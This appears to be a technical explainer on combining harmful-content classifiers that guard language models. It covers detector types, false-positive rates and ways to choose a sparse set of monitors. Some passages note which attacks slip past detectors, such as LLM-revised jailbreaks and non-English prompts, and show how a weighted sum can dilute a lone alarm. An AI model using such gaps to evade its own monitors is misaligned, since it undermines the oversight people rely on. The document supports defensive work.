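# Sparse weighting of harmful-content classifiers: how few monitors a combined filter can run, and what changes when attackers adapt

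## Harmful-content classifiers and how their scores are combined

A harmful-content classifier, also called a detector or monitor, is a program that reads text going into or coming out of an AI model and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) run these classifiers to catch misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of how developers guard against weapons and cyber misuse, lists monitoring among five current safeguards.

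A provider may have several detectors that differ in their inputs, their running costs and the attacks they miss. It then needs a rule, called the combined filter, to turn their scores into one decision to block or flag.

### Kinds of detector

The smallest detectors are prompt classifiers. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two of them, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each processes up to 512 tokens, or word pieces, at a time, which takes the larger model about 92 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor and the smaller one about 19. They are designed to detect only text meant to override the developer's instructions, whether or not the underlying request is harmful.

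A guard model is an LLM that its developer has trained further to judge safety. It can read a prompt alone or a prompt together with the reply. The one that Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe has 28.7 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are at work on any one token, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm. Other guard models write a verdict instead, "safe" or "unsafe". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work in recovering a score from such a model: they take the logits z (the raw outputs, before the model converts them to probabilities) for the two possible answers and compute

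p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

Probes need even less computation. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it protects, the internal numbers that model already computes as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes roughly 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got error rates comparable to those of prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, only someone who has access to the protected model's activations can use a probe on it.

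Prompted LLM judges are among the classifiers that use the most compute. The provider gives a capable model a written policy and the text to be judged, and asks for a verdict, often after some reasoning. The provider can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents judges trained for this job and reports that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. It also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a judge that reasons directly from the policy.

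No single detector catches every kind of attack, which is the reason to have more than one. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested a range of detectors against nine attack methods. The first version of Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, but it let through 94% of the prompts that an attacking LLM had written and revised, and all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. A filter on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, stopped 38% of attacks that append optimised nonsense text and none of the attacks from the other eight methods.

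### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

The filter flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold, t. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering t can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

Providers usually set a classifier's threshold according to the false-positive rate they can accept. Ovalle and colleagues take the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate to a false-positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted error, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on an innocent question about cybersecurity 2. They weight false positives on ordinary traffic so heavily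 because real attacks are very rare in it.

Measures that average over all thresholds can hide how a classifier performs at low false-positive rates. The usual one is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. On English prompts, Meta reports an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for its successor of the same size. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and its successor caught 97.5%.

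Prompted judges have a related weakness. Ovalle and colleagues compared their guard model with the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on harmful requests. The two had similar F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are true, at 88.8% and 88.5%. At a 5% false-positive rate, however, the guard model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to set a threshold between doubtful and clear cases. Comparisons between detectors are therefore most informative at a matched false-positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) lets each monitor flag as many benign prompts as the protected model refuses, and finds that monitors that read activations then have no advantage over the model's own refusals.

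A false-positive rate also depends on which benign inputs are tested. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of innocent security questions and 11.5% of innocent multi-turn conversations about security. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%, respectively. A provider that sells to security professionals would see quite different rates from one whose users mostly want help with spreadsheets.

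### Why filters run at such low false-positive rates

Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. This point comes from computer security, where Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than the detection rate does. Axelsson (2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Only about 1% of people who test positive are ill, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones.

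The same sum works for a filter. Let π be the share of inputs that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true, which statisticians call precision, is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In an illustrative set of a million conversations, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. The true share of harmful traffic varies by provider.

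| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Catching every harmful conversation would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching all 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 900 raises that share from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate F has to fall to about πD, where π is the share of conversations that are harmful and D is the share of those that the filter catches. Rarer harms therefore require a lower false-positive rate.

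Even when harm is fairly common, a few more errors can lower precision considerably. In one test set of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), 6.5% of 945 replies were harmful, and fifteen more false positives and one more miss lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568. Intrusion detection has been slow to reduce false alarms. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still flagged on the order of 1% of benign events, and only rare exceptions got this down to 0.1%.

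LLM filters can do better than that. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That share includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can hardly have been higher than 0.05%. A much higher rate is acceptable for a detector whose alarm only triggers a second, better detector.

### Four rules for combining scores

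Suppose a provider has m detectors. Write f_j(x) for the score that detector j gives to input x, between 0 and 1, and w_j for its weight. The combined score is

S(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + … + w_m f_m(x),

or Σ w_j f_j(x) for short, and the filter flags x if S(x) > t. An active monitor is a detector whose weight is not zero. Weights are convex if none is negative and they sum to one, in which case S(x) also lies between 0 and 1. The provider chooses weights and threshold on validation data, meaning labelled examples that it kept out of the detectors' training.

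Adding scores makes sense only if they are on a common scale. A 0.7 from a cautious probe means something different from a 0.7 from a judge that nearly always answers 0.01 or 0.99. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), which combines models that judge pictures with text, subtracts each model's median from its scores and divides by their interquartile range before averaging. Cunningham and colleagues add logits, which stretch out the differences between scores near 0 and 1.

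The simplest rule is the plain average, with every w_j equal to 1/m. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) has four LLMs rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 10 and takes the mean, to reduce the effect of any one scorer's errors and biases. Only the threshold has to be fitted. But every detector has to run on every input, and a poor detector counts as much as a good one.

A weighted sum lets the provider trust some detectors more than others. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) adds three scores: a trained classifier's confidence, the input's similarity to known attacks, and the output of a general language-inference model. Inputs that score near the threshold go to a human. In the Anthropic system, a probe gets weight 0.55 and a fine-tuned classifier 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, this kind of pair let fewer attacks through than either member alone, and did better than a pair of fine-tuned classifiers. This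 is probably because the probe's scores correlate less with the classifier's than a second classifier's scores do, so the two make different mistakes. The researchers tuned the weights on the same test data they used to measure success, which may overstate the result somewhat, though equal weights performed nearly as well as the best weights.

Under a veto rule, the filter flags x if any one detector's score exceeds its threshold, that is, if f_j(x) > t_j for at least one j. If all detectors share a threshold t, this is the same as comparing the highest score with t. Ovalle and colleagues use this rule inside a single model, which by default flags an item when any of its 14 category scores reaches 0.5. False positives accumulate across detectors under this rule. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of benign inputs will together flag up to 10% of them, or 9.6% if their errors are independent.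 To keep the whole filter's false positive rate at 0.1%, each of the ten would have to run at around 0.01%, where it may catch much less harmful content.

The last rule is a fitted logistic model. It estimates the probability that x is harmful as σ(b + Σ w_j f_j(x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the weights and the constant b are learned from validation data. Because σ is an increasing function, a threshold on this probability is equivalent to one on the weighted sum. The logistic model is therefore also a weighted sum, but its weights are fitted, need not sum to one and may be negative. Training a model on the outputs of other models is called stacking. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) does this with a small neural network instead of the logistic formula. Its best combination used three of the four available detectors and reached an F1 of 87.7%,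 against 86.7% for the best single detector, but took about twice the resources to run.

### How a weighted sum dilutes an alarm

A weighted sum and a veto part ways most sharply when one detector sees something that the rest do not. Say a specialist in some rare attack style has weight 0.2, and the other detectors share the remaining 0.8. An attack in that style comes in. The specialist scores it 1.0, the highest score there is, and the others give it 0.05 each. The combined score is

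0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

With a threshold of 0.5, the weighted sum lets the attack through, whereas a veto would have blocked it. The sum would flag this input only if the other detectors' scores averaged more than 0.375, and those detectors cannot recognise the attack.

With non-negative weights, a detector can trigger a flag by itself only if its weight exceeds the threshold t. Lowering t to 0.2 would therefore let this alarm trigger a flag, but the filter would also flag a benign input that every detector scores at 0.25. Whether the provider can tolerate such false positives depends on how close to zero the detectors score ordinary traffic.

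Lone alarms are common in practice. On the 1,000 internet jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues used, the first Prompt Guard caught everything, while Llama Guard, a guard model that here read only the prompts, missed 56%. A filter combining the two would have received only one alarm for those missed attacks. Diluting lone alarms can still be useful, because it also reduces the effect of a detector that often raises false alarms, and at a prevalence of one in 1,000 most lone alarms may well be false.

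### Why use few monitors

The obvious reason to use few detectors is to reduce computation. A detector with weight zero need not run, but one with weight 0.01 takes as much computation as one with weight 0.9. An average needs all m detectors. A veto can stop at the first alarm, but it nearly always runs the full set too, because benign inputs mostly raise no alarms. Computation grows quickly if the filter also examines variants of a prompt. *SRD-GUARD* scores the original and five rewritten versions, which makes 24 scoring calls for one request. Delay also grows, since the filter must wait for the slowest detector if they run in parallel, or for the sum of their running times if they run in sequence.

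However, the number of active monitors is only a rough guide to cost. Dropping a probe saves almost nothing, while dropping an LLM judge may save most of the budget. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a model as capable as the protected one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

The other reason is that each weight the provider fits increases the risk of fitting noise, and strict filters leave little data to fit. With 10,000 benign validation examples and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ten highest-scoring examples set the threshold. A rule with many free weights can overfit to those ten and perform better on the validation data than on new traffic.

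Tuning the weights sometimes removes detectors even when it isn't designed to. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) searched over convex weights for three signals of risk in a conversation. The default mix had a test AUC of 0.523, barely above chance. The best mix found gave the three signals weights of 0, 0.05 and 0.95 and reached 0.784. Reaching 0.85 required putting all the weight on one signal.

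A provider would rather have a method that deliberately gives some monitors zero weight. The best-known candidate is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A statistical method, the LASSO, uses this penalty to push weights to exactly zero. The question is whether the L1 penalty or another method can find a small set of monitors that catches nearly as much harmful content as the full set at the same false-positive rate, and whether that set still does so once attackers adapt.

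## Why an L1 penalty has no effect on weights that sum to one, and what does

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the LASSO to combine features of two older methods. Subset selection keeps or drops each variable outright, and a small change in the data can lead to a very different choice. Ridge regression shrinks all the weights and is more stable, but it rarely sets one to zero. The LASSO shrinks weights as ridge regression does and also drops some variables.

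It works by making weights smaller, however, and convex weights cannot all become smaller, because they have to add up to one.

### How the LASSO sets weights to zero

Let y_i be 1 if validation input x_i is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The LASSO picks the weights that minimise

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − S(x_i))² + λ Σ_j |w_j|,

where n is the number of validation inputs and S(x_i) is the combined score. The first term measures how badly the combined score fits the labels. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Tibshirani wrote the penalty as an upper limit on Σ|w_j|, which comes to the same thing.

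The L1 penalty produces zeros because lowering a weight by a given amount reduces the penalty equally, however small the weight already is. Lowering a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.01λ, and so does lowering it from 0.92 to 0.91. If the last hundredth of a weight improves the fit by less than that, the weight goes to zero. Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, so the same two steps would reduce the penalty by 0.0003λ and 0.0183λ. Small weights stay nonzero under ridge regression because lowering them further barely reduces the penalty.

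The effect is easiest to see when the detectors' scores are uncorrelated and on a common scale. The LASSO then moves each detector's unpenalized weight toward zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.08 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Ridge regression would shrink all three by the same factor, leaving none at zero.

When detectors are correlated, whether LASSO keeps one depends on what it can add to the others. Let r_j be the average product of detector j's score and the remaining error, y − S(x). At the LASSO solution, r_j equals λ for every detector with a positive weight and −λ for every detector with a negative weight. For a detector with zero weight, r_j lies between −λ and λ. A detector is therefore left out if its score is too weakly related to the error that remains after the others are used.

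The L1 penalty depends on the scale of each detector's scores. If a provider multiplies one detector's scores by ten, that detector needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, and so incurs a tenth of the penalty. Without a common scale, the LASSO would penalise a probe whose scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 more than an equally informative judge whose scores sit near 0 and 1. Tibshirani therefore standardises the variables before fitting.

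Sen and Erdogan (2011), in *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection*, put an L1 penalty on the weights of a stacked ensemble to shorten its running time. Their weights do not have to sum to one. They note that adjusting λ can raise or lower the number of classifiers kept, but cannot set it in advance.

### On the simplex the penalty is a constant

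Convex weights are non-negative, so |w_j| is simply w_j. The L1 norm is then

Σ_j |w_j| = Σ_j w_j = 1

for every set of weights that the provider may choose. The penalty adds λ to the objective everywhere, and adding a constant does not move the minimum. The best weights are the same at λ = 0 and at λ = 1,000.

Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging*, call this the "L1-simplex paradox". They pruned pools of 50 or 100 classifiers on four classification datasets. A LASSO baseline dropped at most 16% of the classifiers, and none on one dataset, while a penalty of a different shape dropped between 68% and 89%. The same obstacle occurs in optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. Each source has a fixed amount to send out, so an L1 limit below that amount is impossible to meet, and a limit at or above it has no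 effect (*Time Parameterized Optimal Transport*, 2025).

If the weights must sum to one but may be negative, the L1 norm equals 1 plus twice the total absolute value of the negative weights. The penalty therefore discourages negative weights, but it has no further effect once none remain.

A different convex penalty would not help. Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, prove that no convex penalty can promote sparsity on the simplex. A function is convex if its value at an average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Li and colleagues ask very little of a sparsity-promoting penalty Ω: putting all the weight on one detector, whichever it is, should cost less than spreading the weight equally over all m. Write e_j for the weights that put everything on detector j. Equal weights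 are the average of e_1, …, e_m, so convexity requires

Ω(1/m, …, 1/m) ≤ (Ω(e_1) + … + Ω(e_m)) / m.

This cannot hold if every term on the right is smaller than the left-hand side.

A convex penalty is symmetric if it stays the same when detectors swap weights. The six orderings of any three convex weights, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A symmetric penalty is the same for all six orderings, and because it is convex, it cannot be larger for their average. No other weights therefore have a smaller penalty than equal weights, so the penalty either pulls towards equal weights or has no effect. The squared penalty of ridge regression pulls towards them, since it is 1 for a single detector and 1/3 for three equal weights.

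The proof rules out only convex penalties that favour small sets of detectors regardless of which detectors they contain. A convex penalty can still remove particular detectors by penalising their weights more heavily. A non-convex penalty can favour small sets in general. Alternatively, a provider can drop the requirement that weights sum to one during fitting.

### Zeros that come from the constraints

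Fitting convex weights without any penalty often sets some of them to zero anyway, because the weights can't be negative. The slope of detector j is the rate at which the error rises as w_j increases. Since the weights must sum to one, giving more to one detector means taking it from another. At the best weights, all detectors with nonzero weight must have the same slope, or shifting weight between them would lower the error. A detector at zero may have a higher slope, in which case the fit would improve if its weight could go below zero.

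*Sparse projections onto the simplex* (Kyrillidis, Becker and colleagues, 2012) uses a formula that shows this. To find the convex weights closest to any list of numbers, subtract the same amount τ from each number and replace negative results with zero, choosing τ so that the final weights sum to one. For (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), τ is 0.15 and the weights are (0.65, 0.35, 0).

The LASSO performs the same operation, except that here the sum-to-one constraint determines τ, the amount subtracted. If the numbers add up to less than one, τ can be negative. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) it is about −0.07, so every number increases and none becomes zero. A provider therefore cannot control how many zeros a simplex fit gives. Kyrillidis and colleagues remark that the constraint brings some sparsity but perhaps not enough.

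Non-negativity matters more for producing zero weights than the fixed sum does. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) links zero weights in combined forecasts to cases where the best unconstrained weights include a negative one, which pushes the constrained solution to the boundary.

### An example with three detectors

Suppose a provider has three detectors and has standardised their scores and the labels to mean zero and variance one. Half the mean squared error is then, up to a constant,

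½ w′Gw − b′w,

where G holds the correlations between detectors and b holds their correlations with the label. The numbers in this illustration are

G = [1, 0.9, 0.2; 0.9, 1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.2, 1] and b = (0.60, 0.53, 0.40).

Detectors 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.9. Detector 3 is the weakest by itself, but its correlation with the other two is only 0.2, so most of what it detects is new.

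To find the best convex weights, try a solution in which only detectors 1 and 3 are active. The slopes are the entries of Gw − b, and these two must be equal:

w_1 + 0.2w_3 − 0.60 = 0.2w_1 + w_3 − 0.40.

This gives w_1 − w_3 = 0.25. Together with w_1 + w_3 = 1 it yields the weights (0.625, 0, 0.375), at which detectors 1 and 3 both have slope 0.10. The slope of detector 2 is

0.9 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375 − 0.53 = 0.1075.

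Detector 2's slope of 0.1075 is higher than the 0.10 of the other two, so moving any weight to it would raise the error. The problem is convex, so no other weights give a lower error. An L1 penalty adds λ to all three slopes, giving 0.10 + λ, 0.1075 + λ and 0.10 + λ. The differences between the slopes are the same for any λ, so the best weights are too.

Now let the provider drop the sum constraint and require only that no weight be negative. The slope of each active monitor, penalty included, must then be zero. Solving the two equations gives

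w_1 = (0.52 − 0.8λ) / 0.96 and w_3 = (0.28 − 0.8λ) / 0.96,

as long as both are positive. Detector 2 stays at zero throughout.

| λ | Weights without the sum constraint | The same weights, rescaled to sum to one | Weights fitted on the simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.542, 0, 0.292) | (0.650, 0, 0.350) | (0.625, 0, 0.375) |
| 0.20 | (0.375, 0, 0.125) | (0.750, 0, 0.250) | (0.625, 0, 0.375) |
| 0.30 | (0.292, 0, 0.042) | (0.875, 0, 0.125) | (0.625, 0, 0.375) |
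| 0.35 | (0.250, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.625, 0, 0.375) |

Detector 2, the near-duplicate, has zero weight even without a penalty, because ordinary least squares would give it a weight of −0.08 and negative weights are not allowed. The penalty instead removes the complementary detector, at λ = 0.35. From λ = 0.6 on, detector 1 is gone too and the filter is empty.

Putting λ = −0.1 into the LASSO formulas for w_1 and w_3 gives exactly the simplex solution. The value is negative because the unpenalised weights add up to only 0.833, so the sum constraint has to raise their total to one, whereas the LASSO lowers it.

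### Dropping the sum constraint and rescaling

The simplest remedy, shown in the table, is to fit non-negative weights with an L1 penalty and then divide them by their sum. In the terms of *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), the provider replaces a convex combination with a conic one, whose weights need only be non-negative. This works because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decisions, so only the ratios between the weights matter. The fitted logistic model never had a sum constraint, so an L1 penalty works on it directly.

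The penalty distorts these ratios. When detectors are uncorrelated, it subtracts the same amount from large and small weights, so the small ones shrink by a larger proportion. In the example, the ratio of detector 1's weight to detector 3's rises from about 1.9 to 7 as λ goes from 0 to 0.3, even though the detectors are unchanged. Li and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to leave few members may drop useful ones, and that correlations between members can make it keep useless ones. In their simulated regressions, the rescaled weights were further from the true weights than those from a simplex fit with no penalty.

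A provider can avoid most of the distortion by using the penalty only to choose the detectors, then refitting their weights without it. Refitting does not help if the penalty has dropped the wrong detector. The LASSO tends to keep one of a group of highly correlated variables and drop the rest, which saves computation, but small chance variations in the data may decide which one it keeps.

### Fitting and then removing small weights

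A provider can also fit convex weights with no penalty, remove every detector whose weight falls below some cut-off, and refit the rest. Li and colleagues point out that the only cut-offs worth trying are the fitted weights. Ten detectors therefore give at most ten candidate sets, and the provider can choose between them using held-out data. In Li and colleagues' regression simulations, this thresholding method and reweighted L1 mostly beat more elaborate methods.

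Some methods combine a penalty with a cut-off. *Sparsity-driven weighted ensemble classifier* (Özgür, Nar and Erdem, 2016) fits non-negative weights with an L1 penalty, then removes the small ones on the grounds that they add little to overall accuracy. On 11 datasets, this left 24 to 40 of 200 decision trees.

However, a useful detector can have a small weight. Near-duplicates may split a weight between them. If two almost identical detectors have weights of 0.15 each and a third, different one has 0.20, a cut-off at 0.18 removes both duplicates and everything they contributed, although together they mattered more than the detector that stays. A detector that specializes in a rare attack style will also have a small weight if the validation data contain few such attacks. Removing one detector at a time and refitting after each removal solves the problem for duplicates, because the remaining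 one takes over the other's weight, but it does not help the specialized detector.

### Reweighted L1

Reweighted L1 uses the room that the impossibility proof leaves for unequal charges. The provider first fits convex weights ŵ_j without a penalty, then fits again on the simplex with the charge

λ Σ_j w_j / ŵ_j.

A detector that got a small weight in the first fit has a high penalty rate in the second, and one that got zero weight stays at zero. In the example, the rates are 1.6 for detector 1 and 2.67 for detector 3, and detector 3's weight reaches zero at λ = 0.5625. The penalty is linear in the weights and therefore convex, so the second fit is no harder than the first.

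This method amplifies mistakes in the first fit. If the better of two near-duplicates gets a weight of zero by chance, it stays excluded. In simulations by Li and colleagues, reweighting worked well on noisy regression data but did not consistently improve on the plain fit in tests without noise.

### Penalties that are not convex

Li and colleagues propose a penalty based on the inverse squared L2 norm, 1 / Σ_j w_j². It equals k when k monitors share the weight equally and is lower than the number of active monitors when their weights are unequal, so it works as a soft count. The example's weights of 0.625 and 0.375 count as 1.88 monitors. In practice, they subtract λ Σ_j w_j² from the objective instead, which also rewards concentration and is easier to minimise. Madiraju and Madiraju use the same term, and it pruned much more than their LASSO baseline.

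In the example, subtracting this term makes the difference between the two active weights

w_1 − w_3 = 0.2 / (0.8 − 2λ).

It grows from 0.25 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 0.3, where detector 3 drops out. Unlike the L1 penalty, the term changes the fit on the simplex.

The drawback is that the problem may have several local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. At λ = 0.2 the best weights are (0.75, 0, 0.25), but (0, 0.66, 0.34) is also a local minimum. A solver that starts near it will select detector 2, the weaker of the near-duplicates. Li and colleagues start from the unpenalised fit and raise λ step by step, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Madiraju and Madiraju start from equal weights, which they found more consistent than random starting points. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the best solution.

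A soft count also overlooks small weights. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 count as 1.04 detectors, yet all three have to run.

Other penalties have similar trade-offs. The minimax concave penalty grows more slowly as a weight increases, and stops growing once the weight passes a certain size. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes its use for picking a few rules out of a large ensemble. Li and colleagues show that on the simplex it ranges from the negative squared norm to something close to a count of active monitors, but the provider has to tune a second setting. If the penalty is instead the inverse of the largest weight, a solver can find the true optimum by solving one convex problem per detector. Li and colleagues thought this too slow for large problems, though the computing time would hardly matter for ten detectors. They also found it less effective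 than their own method in tests.

### Limiting the number of detectors

The provider can limit the number of monitors directly by minimising the error over convex weights of which at most k are non-zero. Kyrillidis and colleagues do this iteratively. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the error, keeps the k largest, and moves those to the nearest point on the simplex. They prove that the last two operations find the allowed point nearest to the adjusted weights. The procedure can still stop at a local minimum, and the provider must choose k.

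It is less clear how much a wrong k matters. When Kyrillidis and colleagues used a cap above five to approximate a mixture of five bell curves, the extra weights were tiny. But in the regressions of Li and colleagues, setting the cap at twice the true number of nonzero weights removed nearly all of the method's advantage over a plain simplex fit. A provider's cap may often come from a limit on computation or delay rather than an estimate of the true number.

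*Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) analyses a greedy search that starts with all the weight on one detector and at each step shifts some of it to the detector with the lowest slope. Each step adds at most one detector, so at most k + 1 are active after k steps. In the example, when all the weight is on detector 1, the slopes are 0.40, 0.37 and −0.20. The search therefore picks detector 3 over detector 2, the near-duplicate, and reaches the best weights in a single step if it shifts the right amount. On larger problems, a detector added early can become unnecessary later, and the basic method shrinks its weight without removing the detector.

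Ranking detectors by how well each does alone and keeping the top few is a poorer idea. In the example, it would keep detectors 1 and 2, even though they detect nearly the same things. *PACE* (2026) lists such ranking among the early approaches to pruning ensembles, before methods that search for sets of detectors with good combined performance.

### Charging for running cost

Since detectors differ so much in running cost, a provider may prefer to penalise cost rather than the number of detectors. If c_j is the cost of running detector j on one input, the obvious penalty is λ Σ_j c_j w_j. This penalty varies across the simplex unless all costs are equal, so it can push the weights of expensive detectors to zero. It is also convex, which makes it easy to minimise.

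But the penalty multiplies each detector's cost by its weight, whereas the provider pays the full cost of every detector it runs. Suppose a probe costs 1 unit per input and an LLM judge costs 100. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, while the real cost is 101. The penalty may well leave the judge with a weight this small, so that it barely influences the decision but still takes up most of the budget.

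The correct penalty is the sum of c_j over all active monitors. Monitor j's term jumps from zero to c_j as soon as the monitor gets any weight, then stays the same as the weight grows. Gradient-based methods cannot use this penalty because it is flat everywhere except at the jumps, so the provider has to compare sets of monitors.

### Trying every subset

That is practical with few detectors. *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (2026) counts 2^d possible active sets for d variables, and far fewer if only a small number may be active. Ten detectors have 1,023 non-empty subsets, or 175 if at most three detectors may run.

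Each detector needs to score the validation data only once. Each subset then needs only a small fit on a table of stored scores with at most ten columns, so an ordinary computer can fit them all quickly. The three detectors in the example form seven subsets. The errors below are scaled so that predicting the average label for every input would give an error of 1.

| Detectors allowed | Best convex weights | Mean squared error |
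|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.940 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.200 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.85, 0.15, 0) | 0.796 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.625, 0, 0.375) | 0.575 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.581, 0.419) | 0.659 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0.625, 0, 0.375) | 0.575 |

Adding detector 2 to detector 1 lowers the error by less than 0.005, while adding detector 3 lowers it by 0.225. Detector 3 alone has a higher error than detector 1 only because the sum constraint forces its weight to be 1, when 0.4 would fit best. It would still be useful as a filter, since rescaling a score does not change which inputs it ranks highest.

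Trying every subset has another advantage. The methods above have to minimise a smooth measure of error, because they follow its slope. A search over subsets can fit the weights in the same way, then compare the subsets on the measure the provider cares about, such as the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It can also take into account the actual burden of running each subset, including the delay from its slowest detector.

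The search becomes impractical as the pool grows. Thirty detectors have more than a billion subsets, although only 4,525 have three members or fewer. Even with a small pool, the best of 1,023 results on the same validation data will look better than it is, because some subsets do well by luck. The instability that Tibshirani found in subset selection applies here too, so another subset might have won if the data had been slightly different. A provider should therefore measure the winner's detection rate on labelled examples that were not used to choose it.

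## What sparse weighting achieves when validation data are representative

When later traffic resembles the validation data, dropping classifiers from a large pool usually reduces accuracy only slightly, as several experiments on ordinary classification problems have found. These results are less informative for a provider with five to ten distinct detectors, because much of the reduction in pool size came from removing near-copies.

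### Stacking experiments on large pools

Sen and Erdogan built 130 classifiers for each of eight public datasets by training 13 types of classifier on ten random subsets. They combined the scores with a weighted sum and chose the penalty strength λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the data and tests on the rest. With a ridge penalty, which keeps every classifier, the weighted sum got 15.59% of test examples wrong on average. With an L1 penalty, it got 15.80% wrong and kept about 67 of the 130 classifiers. With equal weights, it got 19.04% wrong, so fitting the weights affected the error far more than dropping about half the classifiers did.

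The number of classifiers kept varied widely. On one dataset it averaged 37 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 49. On a dataset of 178 wines, the L1 penalty kept all 130 classifiers in every run. This is probably because cross-validation chose λ for accuracy alone, and on so few examples a weak penalty did as well as a strong one. The choice of λ also needed care, since on a dataset of robot sensor readings, accuracy under the L1 penalty fell sharply once λ rose slightly above its best value.

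Sen and Erdogan also tested combiners with more weights. One has a separate weight for each classifier and class, and another lets every class score from every classifier influence the final score of every class. With these combiners, an L1 penalty may set only some of a classifier's weights to zero, and the classifier then still has to run. Group sparsity avoids this by penalising the square root of the sum of a classifier's squared weights, which pushes them all to zero together.

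| Combiner | Penalty | Mean error | Classifiers kept, of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per classifier | Ridge | 15.59% | 130 |
| | L1 | 15.80% | 67 |
| One weight per classifier and class | Ridge | 13.97% | 130 |
| | L1 | 14.73% | 55 |
| | Group | 14.33% | 49 |
| All class scores linked | Ridge | 13.97% | 130 |
| | L1 | 15.21% | 70 |
| | Group | 14.35% | 33 |

A filter that separates harmful from benign inputs has only two classes, so one weight per detector is usually enough. Group sparsity would be useful if a provider gave separate weights to the category scores of a guard model, such as the 14-score model Ovalle and colleagues describe. Setting only 13 of those weights to zero would save no computation, because the model would still have to run to produce the fourteenth score.

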